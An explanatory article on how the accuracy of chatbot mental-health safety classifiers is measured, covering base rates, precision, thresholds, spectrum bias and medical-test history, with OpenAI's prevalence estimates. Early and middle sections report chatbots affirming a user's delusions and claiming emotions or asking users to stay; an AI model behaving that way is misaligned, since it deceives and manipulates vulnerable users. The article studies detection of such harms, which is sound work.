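# Spectrum bias and base rates in evaluating conversational safety classifiers

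## How the accuracy of a chat safety classifier is measured

A safety classifier is a model that reads a message, a conversation or a user's recent activity and labels whether it shows a defined risk. It is separate from the chatbot that writes the replies, although it may also be a prompted language model. Chatbot providers run these classifiers because a small share of their users are in serious trouble, and no staff could read everything that people type.

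Mental health classifiers have three main targets. Crisis covers signs of suicide, self-harm or acute mental illness. Delusion reinforcement means that the chatbot affirms a user's false beliefs. Dependency risk means that the user relies on a chatbot in a way that displaces other people or daily functioning. Unlike crisis and dependency, which are conditions of the user, delusion reinforcement is the chatbot's behavior, so a classifier for it needs the chatbot's messages as input. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, ran open-source classifiers over one user's long delusional exchange with ChatGPT. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement", Futurism reported.

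A chat safety classifier is most like a medical test for a rare disease. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes this comparison in a footnote, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. This effect of rarity largely determines how informative a published accuracy figure is.

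### What a flag sets off

The mildest consequence of a flag is a helpline banner. Anthropic runs a small suicide and self-harm classifier on conversations with its chatbot Claude on Claude.ai, and a flag brings up a banner with crisis services for the user's country. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a similar module in its chatbot Gemini, with a one-touch link to a hotline when a conversation indicates a potential crisis.

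A flag can also change the reply. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that, whichever model the user had picked, conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which spends longer on its answer. Other classifiers check the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI automatically blocks those they identify as going against the model's safety training, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

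According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress, or the police where there is an imminent and credible risk to others. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to nominate a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the adult appears to be at serious risk of self-harm. Reviewers check each case before an alert goes out, and aim to do so in under an hour, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

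The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on the action it triggers. An unneeded banner takes up part of a screen, while an unneeded alert tells a parent that self-harm came up in their child's private conversation.

### Detecting a risk and replying well to it

Many of the mental health safety percentages that providers publish measure the chatbot's replies rather than the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. Neither number measures how often the banner appears when it should. OpenAI reports that an updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, which the company had selected because they were likely to produce bad replies. A chatbot that added a helpline number to everything it wrote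 could do fairly well on a test made up of crises. Anthropic also reports how often Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests (0.075%), which is the closest of its figures to a false-alarm rate, although it measures refusals rather than how often the banner appears.

A classifier and a chatbot can perform differently in the same conversation. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot with a separate classifier that screens the user's messages. Clinicians confirmed 80 sessions with suicidal or self-harm content that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. A chatbot can also give a harmful reply when the classifier has flagged the message and the banner has appeared.

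*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) tests the two steps separately. One language model assigns each user input to one of six crisis categories or to "no crisis". Five chatbots then answer the raw input without seeing that label, and a language model grades each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The two steps are not fully separate, because the grader uses the criteria for the category assigned in the first step. If a suicidal message is mislabeled "anxiety crisis", the grader will assess whether the answer offers breathing exercises rather than whether it checks for immediate danger.

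### The two-by-two table

Suppose a provider draws 1,000 conversations at random, and clinicians read all of them and find a crisis in 20. The classifier flags 67 of the same 1,000. These numbers are invented, but any real evaluation also has to count the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 67 |
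| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all items that are true cases (in this example, 20 of 1,000, or 2%). Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (18 of 20, or 90%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (931 of 980, or 95%). The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 5%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are true cases (18 of 67, or 27%). Nearly three-quarters of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both at least 90%.

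Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table, so adding more harmless conversations of the same kind leaves them where they were. Precision comes from a row that mixes the two columns, and it falls as harmless conversations pile up. The relation is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the example, the numerator is 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. Adding the false alarms, 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, makes the denominator 0.067, and 0.018 / 0.067 gives the same 27%. The calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Before the flag, the odds of a crisis are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by 18, giving 18 to 49, which is a probability of 18 / 67, or 27%.

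The same classifier's precision rises to 95% on a test set in which half the conversations are crises. It drops to 1.8%, or about one true case in 57 flags, in traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%. Specificity would have to reach about 99.91% for half the flags to be right at that prevalence, with sensitivity still at 90%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this. The invented classifier in the table is right 949 times in 1,000, or 94.9%. A classifier that never flags anything is right 98% of the time on the same conversations, and at a prevalence of 0.1% it is 99.9% accurate while missing every person in crisis. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged items that are non-cases, has the same weakness because it is close to 100% whenever cases are rare. Machine-learning papers often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, instead. A classifier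 that never flags anything scores badly on F1, but F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. The classifier in the table has an F1 of 0.41 on the 1,000 conversations and 0.92 on the half-and-half test set.

The table also contains too few cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. The classifier found 18 of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, clinicians would have to read about 20,000 random conversations to find 20 cases. This is the main practical reason developers use curated test sets, which consist of examples written or selected for the purpose.

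### Messages, conversations and people

Every number in the table depends on what counts as one item, such as a message or a person. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that sensitive conversations are routed to another model "on a per-message basis". An alert to a relative, however, concerns a person. Prevalence differs between messages and people. OpenAI estimates that possible psychosis or mania appears in 0.07% of users in a week but 0.01% of messages.

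Error rates also differ depending on whether they are measured per message or per user. Suppose a classifier has a specificity of 99.9% per message, and a user who is well sends 100 messages in a week. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, so specificity per user would be about 90%. Sensitivity is higher per user than per message, because a person in crisis who sends ten messages that show signs of it gives the classifier ten chances to detect it.

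Assuming that false alarms are independent is too pessimistic, because flags tend to cluster. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may lead to psychological harm, such as claiming emotions or asking a user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and ran them on 705 conversations from people whose chatbot use was linked to delusions. Once a behaviour had appeared in one reply, it was roughly four to seven times as likely as usual to appear in the next. No simple formula converts per-message accuracy into per-user accuracy, so an evaluator has to measure accuracy at the level at which action is taken.

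The unit can even change the correct label. A request that looks ordinary alone may mean something else after earlier signs of distress, perhaps in a different conversation. An annotator who saw only that last message would label it a non-case, but might well label it a crisis after reading the whole history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's response to this problem, which is to have a model write "safety summaries". These are short notes on earlier context that the system keeps for a limited time, for use in rare high-risk situations.

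### Thresholds

Most classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a score triggers a flag. The table describes one such choice. With a lower threshold, the same classifier might find 19 of the 20 crises but raise 147 false alarms, for a precision of 11%. With a higher one, it might find 14 and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of 58%. A single pair of sensitivity and specificity is one point on a curve, so two classifiers are hard to compare unless their developers report the whole curve or fix one of the two values at the same level.

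Where to set the threshold depends on what a flag does and who has to respond to it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that some content had escaped blocking, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds. Stamatis and colleagues instead raised their threshold because clinicians could not keep up with the false alarms. They had a language model judge each session four times. At first they sent a session to clinicians if one run flagged it, but later they required three.

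Using two stages can soften the trade-off. In the best system that Akpinar and colleagues tested, a lightweight model screens every reply at a threshold set to keep at least 90% recall, and a language model then examines only the replies that the first model flags. Ash's classifier has a similar design. The second stage can remove false alarms but cannot recover cases that the first stage missed.

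Akpinar and colleagues chose the thresholds for their single-stage detectors that gave the highest F1 on human-labelled replies, which they had sampled to include plenty of positives. This is a common and reasonable way to compare models, but a threshold that balances precision and recall when positives are plentiful will generally be too low when they are scarce. Akpinar and colleagues also warn against assuming that calibration will carry over to deployment traffic.

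### What counts as the truth

Sorting conversations into the table's columns requires a judgement about which ones are crises. This judgement is called the reference standard. It can be a biopsy for some diseases, but for chat it is usually a label from clinicians or trained annotators, and increasingly from an LLM judge, a language model that labels conversations in their place.

Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires first defining what it should flag, and providers define this differently. Anthropic's classifier is meant to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, since its purpose is to spot moments when further resources could help. A flag on a short story about suicide is therefore a true positive. If the classifier were instead meant to identify users at risk, the same flag would be a false positive, and the story would be a hard negative,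 which is a non-case that resembles a case.

People disagree about labels even when they share a definition. Four experts labelled 206 user inputs for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then chose a language model as its judge. On a pairwise version of the measure, the model agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.645 against 0.553), and it labelled the 2,046 test items alone. This agreement makes the model a fair substitute for an expert, but it doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

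Small labelling errors greatly distort measured sensitivity when cases are rare. If the clinicians in the invented example wrongly marked 1% of the harmless conversations as crises, they would add about 10 false cases to the 20 real ones, and a perfect classifier would appear to have a sensitivity of 67%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its apparent sensitivity would be about 9%.

Judging replies seems to be harder still. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies. Their intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was between 0.087 and 0.295, below a usual minimum of 0.40, and they disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists held different but coherent views of good care. If so, averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. OpenAI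 reports that its clinicians agreed on 71–77% of replies, but this figure includes agreement by chance. If each clinician called half of the replies undesirable, it would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54.

Explicit suicidal statements are relatively easy to label. An annotator who reads "I've been thinking about ways to end it all" mostly needs to rule out fiction, quotation and hyperbole, and the surrounding conversation is often enough to do so. Dependency is harder to label because no single sentence reveals it. OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance centers on exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and most of the evidence for that lies outside the chat. Two people may send the same affectionate messages every evening when only one of them has stopped seeing friends. Delusion reinforcement also develops gradually, through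 repeated agreement that would be harmless once, and the annotator may not know whether the belief is false. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot may respond as if this were playful and encourage it by asking curious questions.

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that nobody can label psychological harm from a single turn, because it depends on the user and develops over repeated interactions. They instead label narrow chatbot behaviours that an annotator can see in one reply. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but one person supplied all the human labels, so they could not measure disagreement between people. A correct flag also shows only that the chatbot behaved in a certain way, such as claiming to have feelings, and not whether that harmed anyone.

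### Two ways for the table to go wrong

An evaluator can use the precision formula to estimate precision on live traffic from the sensitivity and specificity measured on a test set, assuming both stay the same. Spectrum bias is the error that comes from measuring accuracy on a mix of easy and hard cases and non-cases that differs from the mix in use. Medical researchers encountered this problem when tests did worse in practice than in early studies. Verification bias is the error that arises when the classifier's output influences which items are checked against the reference standard. In the example, it would arise if the clinicians read only the 67 flagged conversations and missed the two crises among the rest.

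## Medical tests that did worse in practice than in early studies

In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein argued that medical tests did worse in practice than in early studies partly because the studies included too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that many bowel cancers release. They did not explicitly use the term "spectrum bias", but according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, the term grew out of their discussion of the patient spectrum.

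### A cancer test that also picked up inflammation

The Montreal team that developed the CEA test found CEA in the blood of 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum. They did not find it in healthy people or in patients with diseases of other organ systems. In that study, the test had a sensitivity of 97% and no false alarms.

LeBel, Deodhar and Brown tried the test at the Cleveland Clinic and reported the results in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (1972). With the Montreal team's method and main reagents, they detected only 65% of colorectal cancers. After changing the procedure and obtaining a better antiserum, they detected 82% (46 of 56). But the modified test was also positive in 28 of 38 patients with colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis, none of whom had histologic evidence of cancer.

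The value of a positive result therefore depended heavily on the comparison group. Of 14 healthy people, 2 tested positive, so a positive result was 5.7 times as common in people with colorectal cancer as in healthy people. It was only 1.1 times as common in people with cancer as in people with an inflamed bowel. The test was almost useless for telling cancer from inflammation, which a doctor needs to do when trying to explain a patient's bleeding or abdominal pain.

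Among patients with the same diagnosis, such as colitis, some are easy for a test to tell apart from patients with cancer and others are hard. LeBel and colleagues cite another team that found a positive result in only 1 of 41 patients with colitis, and that patient turned out to have cancer. The Cleveland patients were ill enough to need surgery, while most of the other team's were outpatients, and LeBel and colleagues thought this might explain the difference in results.

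Cancers vary in the same way. CancerNetwork's *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* describes a study of 358 colon cancer patients in which CEA was high in only 4% of those at stage I, but in up to 65% of those at later stages. A study that recruits mostly patients with advanced cancer will report a sensitivity that is too high for early cancers, the ones screening is meant to find.

Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, came closer to screening conditions by testing stored blood from 956 people aged 60 or over in an Australian town. Of these, 44 tested positive. Over the four years after the blood was drawn, 6 of the 44 and 18 of the other 912 developed a type of cancer associated with CEA. The test therefore detected 6 of 24 cancers (25%), and doctors had already suspected three of those six. Some of the 18 missed cancers may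 have started after the blood was drawn, so 25% probably understates the test's sensitivity to cancers that were already present.

Spectrum does not explain the whole decline from 97%. The teams also used different assays and cut-offs, and technical problems made 40% of the first Cleveland samples unusable. Still, later evidence is much closer to the disappointing results than to the original one. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* gives a pooled sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86% for colorectal cancer. Comparison groups also still differ between studies. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, a recent meta-analysis, notes that some studies used healthy controls and others patients with benign bowel disease, which may have introduced spectrum bias.

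### The same dipstick in two groups of patients

Comparisons between laboratories allow other explanations. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, avoided most of these by studying one test in one place. They studied a urine dipstick that reacts to signs of white blood cells or bacteria, in 366 consecutive adults whose doctors had ordered a urine test for possible infection. Before any results existed, the doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff then ran the dipstick and a urine culture, which served as the reference standard, without knowing what the doctors thought.

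In the 107 patients whose doctors put the probability of infection above 50%, many of whom had typical symptoms, the dipstick detected 92% of infections (95% confidence interval 82% to 98%). In the other 259 patients it detected 56%, with a wide confidence interval that extended to 79%. The test therefore missed nearly half of the infections in the patients for whom a doctor would most like to use a negative result to rule out infection.

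If Lachs and colleagues had published only one overall sensitivity, it would have depended on the mix of patients who happened to come in. A clinic with more doubtful cases would have measured a lower sensitivity for the dipstick, even with the same strips and the same laboratory.

### Recruiting cases and non-cases separately

In a cohort study, also called a one-gate study, researchers enroll everyone who meets a single criterion, such as a suspected infection, and only then establish who has the disease. In a case-control, or two-gate, study, they recruit people with the disease through one route and people without it through another. This is much cheaper when a disease is rare. But the textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out that case-control studies tend to select people whose disease status is more clear-cut than in clinical practice.

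A hypothetical test shows how this inflates accuracy. It is positive in 1% of people who are clearly well, 30% of people with similar symptoms but without the disease, 70% of mild cases and 99% of severe cases. The table shows its results for three groups of 1,000 people.

| | General population | Specialist clinic | Two-gate study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly well | 900 | 300 | 500 |
| Similar symptoms, no disease | 60 | 200 | 0 |
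| Mild cases | 30 | 200 | 0 |
| Severe cases | 10 | 300 | 500 |
| Prevalence | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 87% | 99% |
| Specificity | 97% | 87% | 99% |

Each kind of person has the same chance of a positive result in all three columns, and only the mix of people changes. The two-gate study leaves out everyone who is hard to classify, so it reports 99% for both sensitivity and specificity. A doctor who used those figures to calculate precision in the general population would expect 80% of positive results to be correct, but the true share is 53%.

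The two-gate study in the table is an extreme example. If researchers recruited mild cases and people who had similar symptoms without the disease, their results would be much closer to those in the clinic. A developer who collects crisis messages and harmless messages separately has also built a two-gate study, and how well it predicts the classifier's performance in use depends on how many difficult messages of each kind it contains.

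### How much the design inflates accuracy

To estimate the size of the effect in real research, epidemiologists have compared studies of the same test that used different designs. They summarize each study with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among cases divided by the odds of a positive result among non-cases:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives)

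For the invented chat classifier in the previous section, the diagnostic odds ratio is (18 × 931) / (49 × 2), or 171. A test that is no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The *relative* diagnostic odds ratio compares study designs. A value of 3 means that studies with a certain flaw report diagnostic odds ratios three times as high, on average, as studies of the same test that don't have the flaw.

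Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 218 test evaluations from 184 studies. Evaluations that compared a diseased group with a separate control group produced diagnostic odds ratios about three times as high as those that did not (relative diagnostic odds ratio 3.0, 95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). This was the largest effect of any flaw they reported.

When a study inflates the diagnostic odds ratio threefold, the effect on sensitivity and specificity can look modest. Suppose the chat classifier's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity came from such a study, so that its real diagnostic odds ratio is 57. If the inflation affected cases and non-cases equally, the real sensitivity would be about 84% and the real specificity about 92%. At a prevalence of 2%, precision would fall from 27% to 17%.

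Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 other studies from 31 meta-analyses and separated two kinds of case-control study. Only five compared severe cases with healthy controls, and their relative diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9 (confidence interval 0.6 to 37.3). One set of these studies, on a test for gram-negative infection, showed severe overestimation, while the other, on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, showed much less. The other 37 case-control studies had a ratio of 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4).

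These estimates fit the idea that extreme participants, rather than separate recruitment alone, cause the inflation, but the intervals are too wide to establish it. The argument rests more on the mechanism than on these numbers. Rutjes and colleagues also found that accuracy was inflated by a factor of 1.5 in studies that did not enroll patients consecutively. They suggest that researchers may leave out complex cases early in a test's evaluation. If researchers instead exclude clear-cut cases because the reference standard is costly or invasive, they will underestimate the test's accuracy.

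Two tests can have the same diagnostic odds ratio but different precision. A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a ratio of 171, as does one with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, yet at 2% prevalence their precision is 27% and 16%. A study flaw that raises measured sensitivity and lowers measured specificity, or the reverse, may therefore barely change the ratio. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* suggests that this may be why both teams failed to detect some biases. For example, checking only some of the negative results tends to raise measured sensitivity and lower measured specificity.

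### Why sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence

Medical students commonly learn that precision depends on prevalence but that sensitivity and specificity do not. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable", although it adds in parentheses that they may vary in practice. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, early writers on diagnostic reasoning, also assumed that the two measures depend on the disease and not on the population.

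The belief is correct as arithmetic, but populations with different prevalence usually differ in other ways too. A specialist sees patients whom other doctors have already selected. More of them have the disease, the disease is often more advanced, and those without it usually have some complaint that resembles it. In the invented example, moving from the general population to the clinic raises sensitivity from 77% to 87% and lowers specificity from 97% to 87%.

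Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined whether test accuracy varied with prevalence in 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses. They excluded case-control studies because researchers set the prevalence in those. In eight of the 23 meta-analyses, prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity, specificity or both. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, but sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Some differences were very large. In studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

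A much larger analysis by Murad and colleagues (2023), covering 6,909 accuracy studies from 552 meta-analyses, found that sensitivity rose and specificity fell as prevalence increased. Compared with the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, the quarter with the highest had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a case and 0.47 times the odds of correctly clearing a non-case. A test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity at low prevalence would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity at high prevalence, and its false-positive rate would double from 5% to about 10%.

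A letter in response, *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, objects that the data points come from different tests for different conditions, and that a study of lung clots has no logical link to one of stomach infection. It also notes that low-prevalence settings require very high specificity, which raises the possibility that people choose tests and cut-offs to suit the setting. The objection about mixing conditions has limited force, because Murad and colleagues ranked prevalence within each meta-analysis and found associations in the same directions when they analyzed each one separately, but their method does not rule out differences in cut-offs.

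Neither analysis shows that prevalence itself alters a test's accuracy, and Leeflang and colleagues explicitly decline to make that claim. But a large difference in prevalence between a study and the place where people will use the test is a warning sign that the mix of cases and non-cases probably differs too. A different mix does not always make accuracy worse. A classifier tested on many hard negatives may have higher specificity in ordinary traffic, where most messages are nothing like a crisis, even as its sensitivity falls because the real cases are less obvious.

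### Bias or "spectrum effect"

Mulherin and Miller (2002) questioned whether "bias" is the right word for these differences. If a dipstick really detects 92% of infections in one group and 56% in another, both figures are correct, and researchers should report them by subgroup instead of treating the difference as an error. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* also uses "spectrum effect" rather than "bias", on the grounds that variation between subgroups is inherent in how tests perform.

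In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a "spectrum effect". They reserve "spectrum bias" for differences that also change the likelihood ratios, and therefore the probability of disease after a test result. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate in one group, and 40% and 5% in another. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 8 in both groups, so it is equally informative in each. In data on 1,781 women who had cervical smears, Elie and Coste found that age, study setting and human papillomavirus test result all affected sensitivity or specificity, but not all of them affected the likelihood ratios.

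This distinction is not clear-cut. In the example, a negative result is much more reassuring in the first group, where the test misses 20% of cases, than in the second, where it misses 60%. The likelihood ratios for positive and negative results together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one of the ratios must change too. Whether that change matters depends on whether people act on positive or negative results.

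The two terms are compatible if "effect" describes the variation between groups and "bias" describes the mistake of applying a figure from one mix of people to another. Subgroup figures help prevent that mistake, but only if the subgroups are large enough to give usable estimates. This is difficult even with 259 patients, as the wide interval for the dipstick's doubtful cases shows. The person applying the figures also has to know how common each subgroup is where the test will be used.

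## OpenAI's estimates of how rare these conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common these conversations are in ChatGPT, as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
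| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The percentages therefore come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the numbers would count them more than once.

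None of these rows measures delusion reinforcement. The first row concerns signs that a user is ill, which can appear even when the chatbot replies well. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 made poor replies in such conversations 65% less common, but does not say how common they were before or after it.

The two columns can be compared only where they use the same definition. If a user counts as showing signs of psychosis or mania when at least one of their messages does, then the figures of 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users mean that affected users send, on average, one such message for every seven messages of any kind sent by the average user. For attachment, the ratio is one to five. This calculation is meaningless for suicide because the message figure includes implicit signs and passing thoughts, while the user figure covers only explicit planning or intent.

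OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis. It warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably because the conversations are so rare, and that they may shift as its definitions, methods and users change. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new percentages, and neither does OpenAI's May 2026 post on recognizing context. The October 2025 estimates describe a smaller user base and an older default model.

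### What an assumed classifier would find

The table shows how a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would perform on a million items at each of OpenAI's prevalence figures. This classifier would be much better than the blood test for bowel cancer in the previous section. The last column gives the specificity needed for half the flags to be correct, with sensitivity still at 95%.

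| Prevalence | True cases | Cases found | False alarms | Precision | Specificity needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (psychosis or mania, messages) | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.99% |
| 0.03% (attachment, messages) | 300 | 285 | 9,997 | 2.8% | 99.97% |
| 0.05% (suicide, messages) | 500 | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% | 99.95% |
| 0.07% (psychosis or mania, users) | 700 | 665 | 9,993 | 6.2% | 99.93% |
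| 0.15% (suicide or attachment, users) | 1,500 | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% | 99.86% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all of the million items in every row are non-cases. Precision rises only because there are more cases to find. Better sensitivity barely helps, because false alarms still far outnumber the cases found. If the classifier found all 500 suicidal messages in the third row instead of 475, precision would rise from 4.5% to 4.8%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% instead would raise precision to 32%.

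Specificity this high is hard to demonstrate. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 500 harmless messages drawn at random, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At a prevalence of 0.05%, that rate would mean a precision of about 7%. To show that specificity is at least 99.95%, a developer would need about 6,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Those messages would have to be drawn at random, because specificity on harmless messages chosen for their difficulty does not carry over to all traffic.

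### What OpenAI has not published about its detectors

In a footnote to the October 2025 figures, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. The rare disease in its medical comparison affects one person in 10,000, and OpenAI estimates that possible psychosis or mania appears in messages at the same rate.

The footnote describes the problem correctly, but OpenAI published no sensitivity, specificity or precision for the detectors behind its estimates, and no confidence intervals for the estimates. It also did not say whether the percentages are the share of messages that its system flagged, or whether it corrected that share for the system's errors.

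The classifier assumed above would flag about 1.05% of all messages, 21 times the true share of 0.05%. If OpenAI simply counted flags to get its estimate of 0.05% for suicidal messages, false alarms could make up at most 0.05% of all messages, so the detector's specificity must have been at least 99.95%. The same reasoning gives at least 99.99% for psychosis or mania. If OpenAI instead checked the flags or adjusted the totals, the detectors could be considerably less specific.

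Even at a specificity of 99.99%, false alarms alone could account for the whole 0.01% psychosis estimate. One additional false alarm per 10,000 messages would double the published figure, so OpenAI's warning about small differences can be taken literally. Missed cases lower the estimate. A detector that finds only half of the true cases and raises no false alarms would produce an estimate of half the true rate, and the published percentages would not reveal the error.

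### From messages to users

The last row of the arithmetic table assumes that the classifier has 99% specificity *per user*. A provider that runs a classifier on every message and counts a user as flagged after any one flag will do much worse than that. The table gives the share of users who are well but get at least one false flag, again assuming independent errors:

| Specificity per message | After 20 messages | After 100 messages |
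|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

If each user sends 100 messages and the classifier has 99% specificity per message, it would flag 63% of users who are well. Even if it also flagged every user with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, who make up 0.15% of users, only about one flagged user in 400 would be a true case. For half of the flagged users to be true cases, specificity per message would have to be about 99.9985%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so a fixed error rate per message produces more falsely flagged users each week.

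These shares would be lower if the false alarms clustered on certain users. In the extreme case, the classifier would flag every message from 1% of the users who are well and none from the rest. The real share of well users who are falsely flagged lies between 1% and 63%. With clustering, fewer people would be affected, but each of them, such as a novelist writing about a suicide or a nurse who asks about overdoses every day, would get more false alarms.

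A provider can reduce false flags by requiring more than one flag before the system reacts. At 99.9% specificity per message, requiring two flags within 100 messages lowers the share of well users who are falsely flagged from 9.5% to about 0.5%, again assuming that errors are independent across messages. However, the system then reacts later, and never reacts to someone who mentions a plan only once.

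An outside test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents shows why this drawback matters, although the results are disputed. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, released by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and none of these accounts produced an alert. If the alerts were active, zero alerts from 13 accounts would put the sensitivity of the whole alert system below about 25%. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that activation can take several hours and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations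 produced alerts.

A system that waits for repeated signs would be expected to produce that pattern, but the pattern also fits OpenAI's explanation, since older accounts had more time to activate. The test covers everything from the classifier to the delivery of the alert, so it cannot show where the failure occurred, but it suggests that low sensitivity is a real possibility.

### Adding a second stage

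A second review of flagged content can also raise precision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a system that does this for self-harm and some other subjects. Small, fast classifiers with high recall first select content that might be relevant. A slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews the selection against a detailed taxonomy. The slower model takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

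Suppose the first stage is the assumed classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. From a million messages at a prevalence of 0.05%, it passes on 475 true cases and 9,995 false alarms. The second stage keeps 90% of the true cases, or about 428. Precision then depends on how many of the 9,995 false alarms it removes:

| False alarms that the second stage removes | False alarms left | Final precision |
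|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 46% |
| 80% | 1,999 | 18% |
| 50% | 4,998 | 8% |
| None | 9,995 | 4% |

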